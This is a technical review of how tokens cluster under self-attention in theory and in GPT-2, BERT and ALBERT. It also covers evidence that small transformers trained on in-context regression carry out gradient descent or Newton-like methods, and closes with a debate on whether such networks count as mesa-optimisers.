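Suppose two tokens are at a right angle, so each has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with the other. At $\beta = 1$, each token's attention weight is 0.73 on itself and 0.27 on the other. Attention to itself doesn't move a token, so each turns toward the other at 0.27 radians per unit of time, and the angle between them shrinks at 0.54. At $\beta = 9$, the weight on the other token is 0.00012, so the angle shrinks about 2,200 times more slowly.

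For any angle $\theta$ between the two tokens, the angle closes at the rate

$$-\dot\theta = \frac{2\sin\theta\; e^{\beta\cos\theta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{\beta\cos\theta}} .$$

| Angle between the tokens | Radians per unit of time, β = 1 | Radians per unit of time, β = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.54 | 0.00025 |
| 60° | 0.65 | 0.019 |
| 30° | 0.47 | 0.23 |

At $\beta = 1$, the angle between two tokens has little effect on how fast they approach each other. At $\beta = 9$, tokens 30 degrees apart approach each other more than 900 times faster than tokens at a right angle. In a longer text, tokens separated by small angles therefore merge quickly into clusters, and the clusters approach one another so slowly that they seem fixed. If one layer counts as one unit of time, 24 layers would reduce a right angle between two tokens by a third of a degree at $\beta = 9$, but would bring the tokens close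 to merging at $\beta = 1$.

Physicists call such a long-lived but temporary state metastable. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) proves that tokens near a suitable arrangement of several clusters stay there for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta$. The energy is nearly flat there, so it keeps increasing as the tokens move, but very slowly. Many disordered physical systems instead get stuck because their energy has numerous local optima. The proof assumes that the tokens have almost clustered already. Bruno and colleagues proved that tokens spread almost evenly over the sphere gather into loose clusters, but *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* points out that these clusters are not tight enough for the theorem to apply.

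Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, estimate how long small clusters last in a related model that moves in separate steps. It has $N$ tokens, each a vector of $N$ numbers, and no token attends to itself. The lifetime in steps scales as

$$\tau \sim \frac{1}{\gamma N}\, e^{\beta \sqrt{N}\,\Delta},$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of each step that comes from attention (0.3 in their simulations) and $\Delta$ is one minus the highest cosine between two clusters. For 1,024 tokens and clusters at right angles, the formula gives about 10 steps at $\beta = 0.25$ and more than 200 billion at $\beta = 1$. It gives only the scale of the lifetime, but simulations with 512 to 2,048 tokens followed it.

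Gao and colleagues also started their model from random vectors. The tokens merged into nearly one direction when $\beta$ was low, and split into many small clusters that did not merge further during the simulation when it was high. At intermediate values, one large cluster formed alongside many small ones. We can therefore learn little about a network with 24 layers from theorems about what happens after unlimited time.

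### Collapse without an energy

Tokens can cluster without climbing an energy. Dong and colleagues proved in *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) that attention without feed-forward layers or residual connections drives the matrix of token vectors toward rank one. The token vectors converge to a single vector doubly exponentially with depth. A number that starts at 0.5 and is cubed at every layer shrinks at this kind of rate, falling to 0.125, then about 0.002, then less than 0.00000001.

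Tokens cluster because attention averages them. A weighted average of several points always lies between them, so repeated averaging tends to bring them together. Geshkovski and colleagues use a similar argument for their model, although it also keeps each token's previous position. If all the tokens start in the same half of the sphere, attention never moves the token nearest the edge of that half any closer to the edge, and the tokens eventually converge to a single point. Random tokens almost surely start in the same half if their vectors have at least as many entries as there are tokens. When the value matrix is the identity, this result holds for any query and key matrices.

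The result about energy needs much stricter conditions. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (Mireles James, 2026) gives a theorem, based on the work of Geshkovski and colleagues, under which attention on a sphere increases the energy. The theorem requires the product $Q^\top K$ of the query and key matrices to be symmetric and equal to the value matrix $V$. Ordinary training imposes neither condition, although some researchers have designed networks that do follow an energy.

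A value matrix that rotates vectors shows what can happen otherwise. Take three tokens on a circle and

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which turns every vector by 45 degrees and lengthens it. According to a result of Mireles James, three tokens that start close together merge, with small differences shrinking to about 0.2% of their size on each trip around the circle. The merged cluster then circles forever. No energy can rise steadily along this path, because the tokens return to the same arrangement after every turn and the energy would have to return to the same value.

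Mireles James also found numerical evidence of chaos in such systems. In one system with 60 tokens, 26 of the 40 computed growth rates of small differences were clearly positive. So clusters in a trained network are not evidence that the network is increasing the interaction energy, and tokens need not settle.

### Causal attention

In a causal transformer, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens don't affect the first. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet prove in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* that if the value matrix is the identity, the first token stays fixed and all the others eventually converge to it, for any query and key matrices and almost any starting arrangement.

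With causal attention, the dynamics are no longer a gradient flow, because the later token in a pair moves toward the earlier one without affecting it, whereas gradient ascent on a pairwise energy would move both toward each other. The proof therefore has to treat the tokens one by one.

With causal attention, the original energy can fall even when all the matrices are the identity. In one example with $\beta = 1$, five tokens lie on a circle, the first at 0 degrees, the second at 90 and the other three at 180. The second token moves toward the first at 0.27 radians per unit of time. The last three follow more slowly, at 0.24, 0.15 and 0.11, because they also attend to themselves and to each other. The gap between them and the second token therefore grows. In units of $e^{\cos\theta}$, the approaching pair gains energy at a rate of 0.27 and the separating pairs lose it at a combined rate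 of 0.31. The total therefore falls, whereas with full attention it would have to rise.

Other steadily changing quantities may still exist in special cases. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that used such a quantity to prove that tokens converge to a single cluster when they all start in the same half of the sphere. The paper reports that no such quantity is available in its more general setting.

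Causal attention also produces long-lasting clusters. Karagodin and colleagues simulated 200 tokens on a circle with $\beta = 64$. By time 150 the tokens had formed seven clusters, which barely moved through at least time 500. A token that starts far from every earlier token is only weakly attracted to them, so it stays nearly still and later tokens gather around it. These isolated tokens account for only some of the clusters. A looser rule for identifying cluster centres finds more of them, but also picks out some tokens that move and merge. If real models worked like this, word order would affect which tokens became centres.

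### A conjecture about the final clusters, and a counterexample

With other value matrices, the first token moves toward $\xi$, the direction that $V$ stretches most, or toward $-\xi$. Karagodin and colleagues conjectured that if the eigenvalues of $V$ are positive and all different, all later tokens end at one of these two points, regardless of the query and key matrices.

Nguyen and colleagues partly prove the two-cluster result. They state in their abstract that it holds whenever the largest eigenvalue is positive, but their theorem also restricts the query and key matrices. Yi (2026) explains in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* that the theorem assumes earlier tokens have settled at $\pm\xi$ and shows only that the next token keeps returning near one of these points, not that it stays there. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a token that ends elsewhere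 must lie in a plane spanned by $\xi$ and one other eigenvector.

Yi disproves the conjecture with two tokens on a circle and a value matrix that multiplies the horizontal coordinate by 8 and the vertical one by 3. The direction $\xi$ is therefore horizontal, and the first token settles at a point such as (1, 0). The attention score between two tokens is 1.93 times the product of their vertical coordinates.

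Now put the second token at (−0.8, 0.6). Its score with the first token is 0 and its score with itself is 0.69, the logarithm of 2, so it gives itself twice as much weight. The attention output is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(8,\,0) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-6.4,\,1.8) = (-1.6,\,1.2) = 2\,(-0.8,\,0.6).$$

This points in the token's own direction, so the token does not move, even though it is 37 degrees away from $-\xi$. The token also returns to this position after a small push. If it is pushed toward the horizontal axis, its score with itself falls and the first token pulls it away from $-\xi$. If it is pushed further from the axis, that score rises and its own value vector pulls it back toward $-\xi$. In Yi's simulation of 20,000 random starts, 38.05% ended off the horizontal axis.

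The counterexample also does not depend on unusual attention matrices. Yi proves that similar examples exist when the query and key matrices are equal and invertible, in any number of dimensions, and when the tokens move in discrete steps. Three tokens can form three stable clusters at least 90 degrees apart. If $V$ stretches two or more directions equally and all others less, every resting arrangement except a single cluster is unstable, and Yi proves that the tokens converge to one cluster in several such cases.

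The final arrangement thus depends on how the attention scores and the value matrix interact. These results still assume a single head with the same weights at every depth and no feed-forward layers, so they show what attention can do but don't establish that trained language models do it.

### Clusters in GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT

A 2026 series on the forum LessWrong compares this theory with real networks. *Part 1* covers four sizes of GPT-2, and BERT and ALBERT, two model families in which tokens attend in both directions. ALBERT is closest to the theory because it applies the same weights at every layer, which also let the experimenters run it for more layers than it had in training. They also tested GPT-2 Large and ALBERT-base with random weights. The prompts included a Wikipedia article, a passage from the Iliad, French prose and Python code, and ranged from about 23 to 512 tokens.

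The main measure is the share of token pairs with cosine similarity above 0.9. The post also reports effective rank, which estimates how many directions the vectors occupy and equals 1 when they all lie along one line.

| Model | Pairs with cosine above 0.9 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, trained | reaches 87–97% | about 1.6 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | about 1–16% | about 5–55 |
| GPT-2 Large, random weights | about 75% | not given |
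| ALBERT-base, trained, 12 layers | about 0% | not given |
| ALBERT-base, trained, run for longer | about 100% | about 1.4 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, trained, up to 48 layers | below 30% | above 55 |
| ALBERT-base, random weights | 100% by about layer 3 | 1.1–1.6 |

The post concludes that clusters form in every model on every prompt. This claim is weak for some models because the clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, was set to accept groups as small as two tokens, and even a fairly random cloud of points will contain some close pairs. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-2 XL's share was as low as GPT-2 Large's, while the smaller GPT-2 models had much higher shares, so size or depth may matter within this family.

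Evidence that the clusters are metastable is limited. In the trained ALBERT-base, run for 48 layers on the Wikipedia text, the experimenters tracked about 287 clusters and recorded about 57 mergers. Clusters lasted about 5 layers on average, and the longest-lived lasted about 27. The experimenters do not rely on their estimate of how much slower merging is than formation, because the detector also counts a completely collapsed network as a long stable period. Random ALBERT collapsed at once and stayed collapsed, so it seemed to confirm the theory.

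The post also examined whether attention keeps the clusters apart. It used the Fiedler value, which is close to 0 when the tokens split into groups that hardly attend to each other and higher when attention mixes them. Trained GPT-2 scored close to 0, but so did GPT-2 Large with random weights. The causal mask alone therefore produces a low value, so the post draws no conclusion about GPT-2. ALBERT has no causal mask. With random weights, all its heads mixed the tokens, with a value of about 0.97, but after training, some heads kept groups separate. This is the post's best evidence that training itself adds grouping.

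### A direction shared by all tokens

A high cosine between two tokens doesn't necessarily mean they have merged. Suppose every token's vector in a text is the sum of a shared component of length 4 and an individual component of length 1, and that all the components are at right angles to one another. The cosine between any two tokens is then 16/17, or 0.94, so every pair counts as clustered. If we subtract the shared component, all the cosines become zero.

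Something like this probably explains part of the figure for GPT-2 Small. Fully merged tokens would have ruined its predictions, yet GPT-2 Small is a working language model. A shared vector would do much less harm. Apart from its effect on normalisation, it adds the same scores to the vocabulary at every position, and the part of each token's vector that isn't shared can still make the predictions differ. Likewise, an effective rank of 1.6 shows that most of the vectors' length lies along very few directions, but the rest may still matter.

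Token vectors can come to share a direction without attracting one another. GPT-2's layers add the same learned bias vectors at every position, which could cause this in the trained model. In a network with random weights, nearly uniform attention could cause it by adding almost the same average to every token. Subtracting the average vector at each layer before computing the cosines would show how much clustering remains in each case.

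One of the post's measures, linear CKA, does subtract this average. It compares the pattern of similarities among all the tokens in one layer with the pattern in the next. Its value stayed close to 1 over runs of several layers and dropped sharply between them, so the tokens' relative positions are often stable within a run. This could reflect metastable clusters, but it would also happen wherever the layers make only small changes.

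### The energy in trained and untrained networks

The experimenters calculated the interaction energy after every layer, for several values of $\beta$, and recorded a violation whenever it fell by more than 0.1%. Every trained model had at least one violation on every prompt and at every $\beta$, although the energy still rose overall. Trained networks therefore do not increase this energy steadily from layer to layer, even though their tokens end up more alike than they began.

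The post suggests that the models learn where to lower the energy to prevent collapse. The controls only partly support this. With random weights, ALBERT's energy rose steadily at $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, but sometimes fell at high $\beta$ when the model was run for many layers. The energy of GPT-2 Large with random weights fell at some point on most prompts. The post attributes these falls to rotations by the random matrices, which fits the circling tokens in Mireles James. The causal mask is another possible cause, since the energy can fall under causal attention even with identity matrices. Because the energy also falls in untrained GPT-2, a fall in trained GPT-2 is not evidence that the model learned to push tokens apart.

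The theorem about the energy does not cover these networks, because their value matrices are not tied to their query and key matrices and their feed-forward layers can move a token in any direction. The violations don't contradict the theorem, but they show that its result does not extend to these networks.

The post also claims to have falsified a prediction that tokens collapse faster when their vectors have more dimensions, because ALBERT-xlarge collapses more slowly than ALBERT-base. But in the theorem it cites, Geshkovski and colleagues state only that tokens converge to one point in three or more dimensions, not how fast. The post's own explanation is that collapse is faster when the value matrix has a larger spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue). The radius averaged about 3.21 in GPT-2 Medium and 1.38 in GPT-2 Large. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it rests on a handful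 of models that differ in other ways, and the calculation leaves out the output matrix that attention applies after the value matrix.

### Token geometry and next-token loss

*The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that prompts with a higher next-token loss had tokens with a higher intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally. If merged tokens make prediction impossible, one might instead expect texts with more widely spread tokens to have a lower loss. The study also measured cosine similarity and the overlap between tokens' neighbours in different layers, and it compared ordinary text with text whose tokens had been shuffled.

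Tokens can have a low intrinsic dimension without collapsing together. A thousand points along a curve have an intrinsic dimension of one, but they can all be far apart, and an output head can still map them to different predictions. The correlation between dimension and loss may also come from the texts. A repetitive or formulaic passage is easy to predict and contains fewer distinct contexts, which would give it both a low loss and a simpler arrangement of tokens. To show that the arrangement affects the loss, an experimenter would have to change the arrangement within the same text and measure the loss again.

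### Does training add clustering or resist it?

Random weights produced more collapse than trained weights in both direct comparisons. In GPT-2 Large, about 75% of token pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with random weights, compared with at most 16% after training. ALBERT-base collapsed by about layer 3 with random weights, but had hardly any such pairs after 12 layers when trained. A shared direction may inflate all these figures, but the two comparisons agree, and the next-token loss clearly favours keeping the tokens distinct.

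Learned repulsion is one way to do this. Karagodin and colleagues found attention heads in ALBERT whose value matrices have a negative leading eigenvalue, which in their model makes tokens push each other apart. Sharper attention could have a similar effect. According to the post, ALBERT starts with nearly uniform attention, which corresponds to $\beta$ near zero, where two tokens at a right angle approach each other at about 1 radian per unit of time. Raising $\beta$ to 9 would slow them by a factor of about 4,000 without any repulsion. One could measure how much sharpness contributes by scaling up the query and key weights in a random network until its attention was as concentrated as a trained network's.

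Training also seems to add some grouping. The trained ALBERT had heads that separated tokens into groups and formed several lasting clusters, while the random version passed through many brief clusters before reaching a single one. The post reports that the most stable groups mostly contained different words rather than repeats of one word. But neither this grouping nor the resistance to collapse requires a second objective, because both can help the network predict the next token.

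When the experimenters applied the trained ALBERT-base layer more than the 12 times used in training, the tokens collapsed by about the 24th application. The learned weights kept the tokens apart through the first 12 applications, where the training loss depended on their separation, but not for much longer.

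## Transformers trained on regression that learn gradient descent

The clearest evidence that a forward pass can run an optimisation algorithm comes from small transformers trained on regression problems. Each prompt contains a few examples of a numerical rule and one new input, and the network has to predict its output. The experimenters know the rule and the standard ways of inferring it, so they can compare the network's answer with the prediction from a gradient step on the same examples.

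### The task and the construction

In the main experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, every prompt uses a new random rule $w$, a list of ten numbers. The prompt contains ten inputs $x_i$, each a list of ten random numbers between −1 and 1, and their outputs $y_i = w \cdot x_i$. Each token holds one input and its output, except the final query token, which holds a new input and a zero in place of the output. Training reduces the squared error of the network's prediction for the query. Since the rule changes with every prompt, the network cannot store it in its weights and has to learn to infer it from the examples.

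One such method is gradient descent on the average error over the $N$ examples,

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2 .$$

A step of size $\eta$ from a first guess $w_0$ gives

$$w_1 = w_0 - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w_0\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i .$$

Von Oswald and colleagues found matrices that make a single attention head do the same. They leave out the softmax, so the head weights each value by the plain dot product of its key with the query. This is called linear attention. The matrices are

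$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ w_0^\top & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I ,$$

where $P$ is the projection applied to the head's output. The keys and queries keep a token's input and drop its output. The value is the error $w_0 \cdot x_i - y_i$ of the first guess on that example. The head therefore adds up the errors, each multiplied by the dot product of its input with the query's input, which is how the gradient step changes the prediction.

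Take the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), the query input 4, a first guess of $w_0 = 0$ and a step size of 0.2. The errors of the first guess are −3 and −6, so the gradient is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-3\cdot 1 - 6\cdot 2) = -7.5 .$$

The step moves $w$ from 0 to 1.5, and the prediction for 4 is 6. In the attention head, the keys are 1 and 2, the query is 4, and the values are −3 and −6. The dot products are 4 and 8, so the head's output is

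$$\tfrac{0.2}{2}(-3\cdot 4 - 6\cdot 8) = -6 .$$

The network adds this to the zero in the query token, and a final change of sign gives the same prediction, 6.

The head also updates the example tokens to (1, 1.5) and (2, 3), whose second entries are the residuals under the rule $w = 1.5$. A second layer with the same matrices uses these residuals to move the prediction to 9, as a second gradient step would. The transformer matches gradient descent's predictions by updating the data instead of $w$, which it never represents explicitly.

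### How closely trained layers match

When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer from random weights, it ended up very close to this construction. On 10,000 new prompts, its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size. The weights also matched, up to an arbitrary scale. When the researchers corrected for that scale and averaged the trained matrices with the constructed ones, the resulting layer had the same loss as either.

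The two also failed in the same way, which is stronger evidence than succeeding alike, since any good regression method would succeed on familiar prompts. Both became much less accurate when the inputs were larger than in training. Both diverged when applied repeatedly, because training had tuned them for one step. With every step shrunk to 75% of its size, both reduced the error steadily over 50 repetitions.

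However, a single linear layer has few alternatives. Starting from $w_0 = 0$, one gradient step predicts

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}}),$$

which is a sum of the known outputs weighted by similarity to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that this is also kernel smoothing, a statistical method that involves no descent. The "errors" in the first layer of the worked example are only the outputs with their signs reversed. A layer has to use the remaining error of an earlier fit only from the second step on, so deeper networks provide the better test.

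Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could explain most of the difference with a variant they call GD++, in which each layer also transforms the inputs,

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j ,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs. If the loss has curvature $\lambda$ in some direction, this changes it to $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, curvatures of 5 and 1 become 1.25 and 0.81. Plain gradient descent has to keep its steps small enough for the steep direction and so moves slowly along the shallow one. After the transformation, one step size suits both.

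GD++ made nearly the same predictions as a trained five-layer network when it had a separate step size and $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in total. Averaging the weights worked for networks that repeat one layer, but raised the loss in the five-layer network. The evidence therefore shows only that the five-layer network behaves like GD++, and it could be using another algorithm that behaves similarly.

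The match with gradient descent was also weaker when the model used the components of ordinary language models. A softmax attention layer with one head could not reproduce a gradient step. Adding a second head closed much of the gap by cancelling the unwanted constant that the softmax introduces. Layer normalisation worsened both the loss and the match. A feed-forward layer before the attention layer helped with nonlinear functions such as sine waves by computing features to which the attention layer could fit a linear rule.

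Von Oswald and colleagues also tried placing inputs and outputs in separate tokens, since text does not put each question and its answer in one token. A two-layer network then reached the loss of only one gradient step and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before the network's loss dropped, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the neighbouring token. The researchers infer that the first layer copies each output into its input's token and the second takes the gradient step. This worked only when the first layer had a softmax.

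### The best possible linear layer

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved what a single linear attention layer should do. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed with variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ along their main directions, and each prompt contains $n$ examples. The layer with the lowest training loss takes one gradient step from zero, with a separate step size for each direction:

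$$\eta_i = \frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

With input variances of 4 and 1 and 20 examples, the step sizes are 0.22 and 0.77. The layer takes larger steps in directions where the inputs vary less, because the loss is flatter in those directions. With only two examples, the step sizes fall to 0.12 and 0.25, because a smaller sample gives a less reliable estimate of the rule. Ahn and colleagues cite later work proving that ordinary training reaches this optimum.

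This is a stronger claim than Wu and Varshney's preconditioned gradient. Almost any step that lowers the loss counts as a preconditioned gradient step if the matrix can be chosen separately for each step. Here the matrix is the same for every prompt and the theorem gives its entries in advance, so a trained layer could fail to match it.

The theory is weaker for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues set some of the weights to zero and proved that certain algorithms are critical points, where the gradient of the training loss is zero or arbitrarily close to it, but did not prove that these algorithms are the best ones. They then trained three-layer networks on prompts with 20 examples and inputs of five numbers. The loss approached zero, and each layer's free matrix approached the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, up to scale, rather than the identity matrix, which would have meant plain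 gradient descent.

This experiment cannot show that training leads to gradient descent rather than other methods. Ahn and colleagues also prove that, with those weights set to zero, the network performs preconditioned gradient descent whatever the remaining weights are, so training could only change the preconditioner. When a looser restriction let layers transform the inputs as well, training produced a method like GD++, with smaller steps in early layers and larger ones later.

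### Learning from sequences

In all these experiments, the training task was regression itself. The same group as in the 2022 study followed it up in 2023 with training closer to language modelling. Each sequence came from a simple dynamical system, in which a hidden vector changes at every step by

$$h_{t+1} = W h_t + \text{noise}.$$

The matrix $W$ is a random rotation or reflection, new for each sequence. The network received one observation of the system per token and had to predict the next, with the squared error counted at every position. The group's hypothesis was that the network fits a matrix $\Phi$ to the part of the sequence seen so far by reducing

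$$\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert\Phi\rVert^2 ,$$

where $s_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and the last term keeps $\Phi$ small. It would then apply $\Phi$ to the latest observation.

To fit $\Phi$, a network first needs to combine each observation with the previous one. The first layer of a seven-layer transformer attended almost entirely to the current and previous tokens, regardless of their content. A linear probe, a linear map trained to read a quantity from internal vectors, could then recover earlier observations from the current token's vector. When each observation showed only part of the hidden state, the vectors contained information from further back. This fits the hypothesis, since determining a state of ten numbers observed five at a time takes at least two observations. For non-linear systems, the early layers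 developed features that matched those in the program that generated the data.

The evidence about the later layers comes partly from two more probes. One read out the next observation, and it became more accurate with depth and with the length of the sequence. The other looked for the current observation multiplied by

$$\left(S_{t-1}S_{t-1}^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\right)^{-1},$$

where $S_{t-1}$ contains the earlier observations. This quantity is useful because a network that has it needs only one gradient step to reach the exact minimum of the loss above. The second probe also improved with depth, which suggests that the layers correct for curvature as well as reducing the error. Probes show that a quantity is present, but not that later layers use it.

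The comparisons with explicit algorithms are more convincing. A single linear layer again implemented one gradient step almost exactly. In six-layer linear networks, the trained matrices were so regular that 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each head with almost no change in loss. For complete transformers with softmax, feed-forward layers and normalisation, the researchers tuned their proposed algorithm to predict as well as possible, without fitting it to the network. When the algorithm ran for as many steps as the transformer had attention layers, its error fell with sequence length in nearly the same way as the transformer's.

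The group also replaced the softmax transformers' attention layers, one at a time, with a linear layer trained to reproduce the original layer's outputs. Replacing any layer after the first hardly changed the loss when the observations had enough entries. The first layer could not be replaced with a linear one, as expected if it copies tokens. The result for the later layers counts against the rival idea that they look up the most similar earlier observation and repeat what followed it, because such a lookup needs the sharp focus that a softmax provides.

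The most telling result is a mistake the trained transformers made on ordinary regression prompts, which follow the order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. The first layer pairs every token with the one before it, so it creates the useful pair $x_1 \to y_1$ but also the meaningless pair $y_1 \to x_2$. A prompt with $n$ examples contains $n-1$ meaningless pairs. The transformers' error fell as examples accumulated, but stayed above the best achievable level and rose briefly at the start. A standard least-squares program, given the same mixture of useful and meaningless pairs, showed a similar error curve. Adding a trained separator token between examples reduced the problem.

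The inner objective in these networks is next-token error on the part of the sequence already seen, so it is hardly an alternative to next-token prediction. The group used the same idea to design a layer that solves the regression outright.

### When next-token training produces a gradient step

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, studied when training of this kind leads to gradient descent. They analysed one linear attention layer trained on noiseless sequences of complex vectors in which each entry rotates by a fixed angle at every step. They proved that training converges to a layer that performs one gradient descent step on the least-squares loss if the initial weights have a simple diagonal form and the first vector comes from a suitable distribution, such as a normal distribution with independent entries.

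The resulting predictor can still be poor. With normally distributed starting values and long sequences, its predictions are on average only a fifth of the correct size. For a long sequence, the layer multiplies the correct value of each entry by about $a x^2$, where $x$ is the entry's starting value and $a$ is the learned step size. When the starting values have variance 1, training settles on $a = 1/5$, so an entry that starts at 1 gets 20% of its correct value, one that starts at 2 gets 80%, and one that starts at 3 gets 180%. To predict every entry correctly, a single gradient step would need a different step size for each, but the layer has only one. The layer does predict correctly if every sequence starts with a single non-zero entry of a fixed size.

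Zheng and colleagues also proved that if every sequence starts with a vector of ones, the trained layer does not perform plain gradient descent. Their simulations suggest it uses a preconditioner instead. One layer therefore learns plain gradient descent from particular kinds of data, not from next-token training in general.

In *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025) moved to data with discrete states, as in text. Their prompts contain several short chains of zeros and ones with the same transition probabilities, and the network must predict the last state of a new chain. They show that a deep linear transformer with a certain weight structure can be described as preconditioned descent on many objectives at once, including squared error and another that is cubic or quadratic depending on one of the chain's states.

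In a trained ten-layer network, these objectives fell over the first layers, but beyond a certain depth they all rose. Ding and colleagues suggest that the restricted weights may be responsible. The rise is also a reason to doubt that the network minimises these objectives, which are unusual functions derived from its own update rule. Adding layers still improved prediction. For chains with three possible states, accuracy rose from 55% with one layer to 98% with three.

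### Newton's method and closed formulas

Several algorithms reach the same least-squares answer but differ mainly in how fast they reach it. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this difference in speed to compare trained transformers with gradient descent and with an iterative form of Newton's method. Newton's method is second-order, so it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

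In the worked example, the curvature is 2.5, and the best rule is the starting slope of 7.5 divided by it, which is 3. Newton's method finds the reciprocal of the curvature without dividing, by repeating

$$m \leftarrow 2m - 2.5\,m^2 .$$

Starting from $m = 0.2$, this gives 0.3, 0.375 and 0.398, approaching 0.4. Multiplying each value by 7.5 gives a rule, and multiplying the rule by 4 gives a prediction for the query, whose correct answer is 12.

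| Prediction | Gradient descent, step size 0.2 | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 9 | 9 |
| Third | 10.5 | 11.25 |
| Fourth | 11.25 | 11.95 |
| Fifth | 11.63 | 11.9998 |

Gradient descent halves the relative error at each step, whereas Newton's method squares it.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer with softmax attention on prompts of up to 40 examples, with inputs of 20 numbers. They fitted a new output map to every layer and found how many steps of Newton's method, and how many of gradient descent, best reproduced that layer's errors. From about layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to roughly three more Newton steps. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match successive layers grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

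The difference was larger when half of the input directions had 100 times the variance of the other half. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still matched 21 steps of Newton's method. The high-variance directions changed with every prompt, so a preconditioner fixed in the weights, like the one in the theorem by Ahn and colleagues, could not have corrected for the curvature. The network must have done so using the examples in the prompt.

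This rules out plain gradient descent in these networks, but it does not show that they use Newton's method specifically. Fu and colleagues found an equally regular match with BFGS, another method that uses curvature, and claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method. Unlike the 2022 study, theirs compares behaviour, not weights. Their proof that a transformer can run $k$ Newton steps in $k+8$ layers uses simplified attention without softmax or the causal mask.

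The disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because GD++ also uses the prompt to correct for curvature. After $k$ steps, plain gradient descent combines powers of the curvature up to about $k$, and Newton's method up to about $2^{k+1}$. Each GD++ layer turns the curvature $\lambda$ into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, which triples the highest power, so its powers also grow exponentially with depth. Fu and colleagues note that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found a variant of gradient descent that can mimic Newton's method.

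Small networks may calculate the answer directly instead of iterating. For a rule through zero with one input, least squares has a closed formula, $\sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2$, which gives 15/5 = 3 in the worked example. Attention easily produces the sums of products, and layer normalisation can do the division because it divides a vector by a measure of its spread. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a small transformer built this way and reports that trained versions may use different methods in different training runs.

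A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), reports a network that did learn the closed formula. Its training penalised the absolute size of the weights and used the least-squares answer as the target. The paper suggests that the network's small size favoured the formula and that gradient descent may become useful in larger networks. Both papers call the experimental evidence for trained gradient descent "still unclear". That is too sceptical for single linear layers, whose trained weights match the construction, but reasonable for deep networks with the usual components.

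Theorists have also extended this work to logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label and has no closed-form solution. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) compares trained transformers of up to 40 layers with Newton's method on this task. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proposes a version of gradient descent that rescales the gradient. It also cites a 2024 study of adversarial attacks, small changes to a prompt that cause large errors. In that study, attacks on in-context linear regression transferred poorly between transformers trained from different random starting points, and between transformers and classical algorithms. Transformers that agree with an algorithm on random prompts can therefore differ from it on adversarial ones.

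### Whether this makes the network an optimiser

In the comments on the link post *Paper*, davidad and nostalgebraist disagreed about whether the 2022 networks are real mesa-optimisers. Nostalgebraist objected that the networks cannot take on a new objective, and that one can always find some function that a program optimises.

The best answer to nostalgebraist is that the objective was not chosen after the fact to fit the network. The hypothesis that the network minimises squared error on the prompt's examples predicted the trained weights, the divergence under repetition and the errors caused by meaningless pairs. The function being minimised also changes with the prompt. New outputs move its minimum, and repeating an example doubles that example's weight. The objective of a least-squares routine in a statistics package also changes only with its data, and most people would say that the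 routine optimises.

Nostalgebraist's side can reply that changing the data is different from changing the goal. Suppose the examples are (1, 3), (2, 6) and (1, 30), where the 30 is a typing error. Minimising squared error gives the rule "times 7.5", while minimising the sum of absolute errors gives "times 3", which ignores the mistake. Making the constructed network minimise absolute errors would require changing what every layer computes, because the step would depend on the sign of each error and not on its size. The network has no separate part that represents the goal and could be replaced while the rest keeps working.

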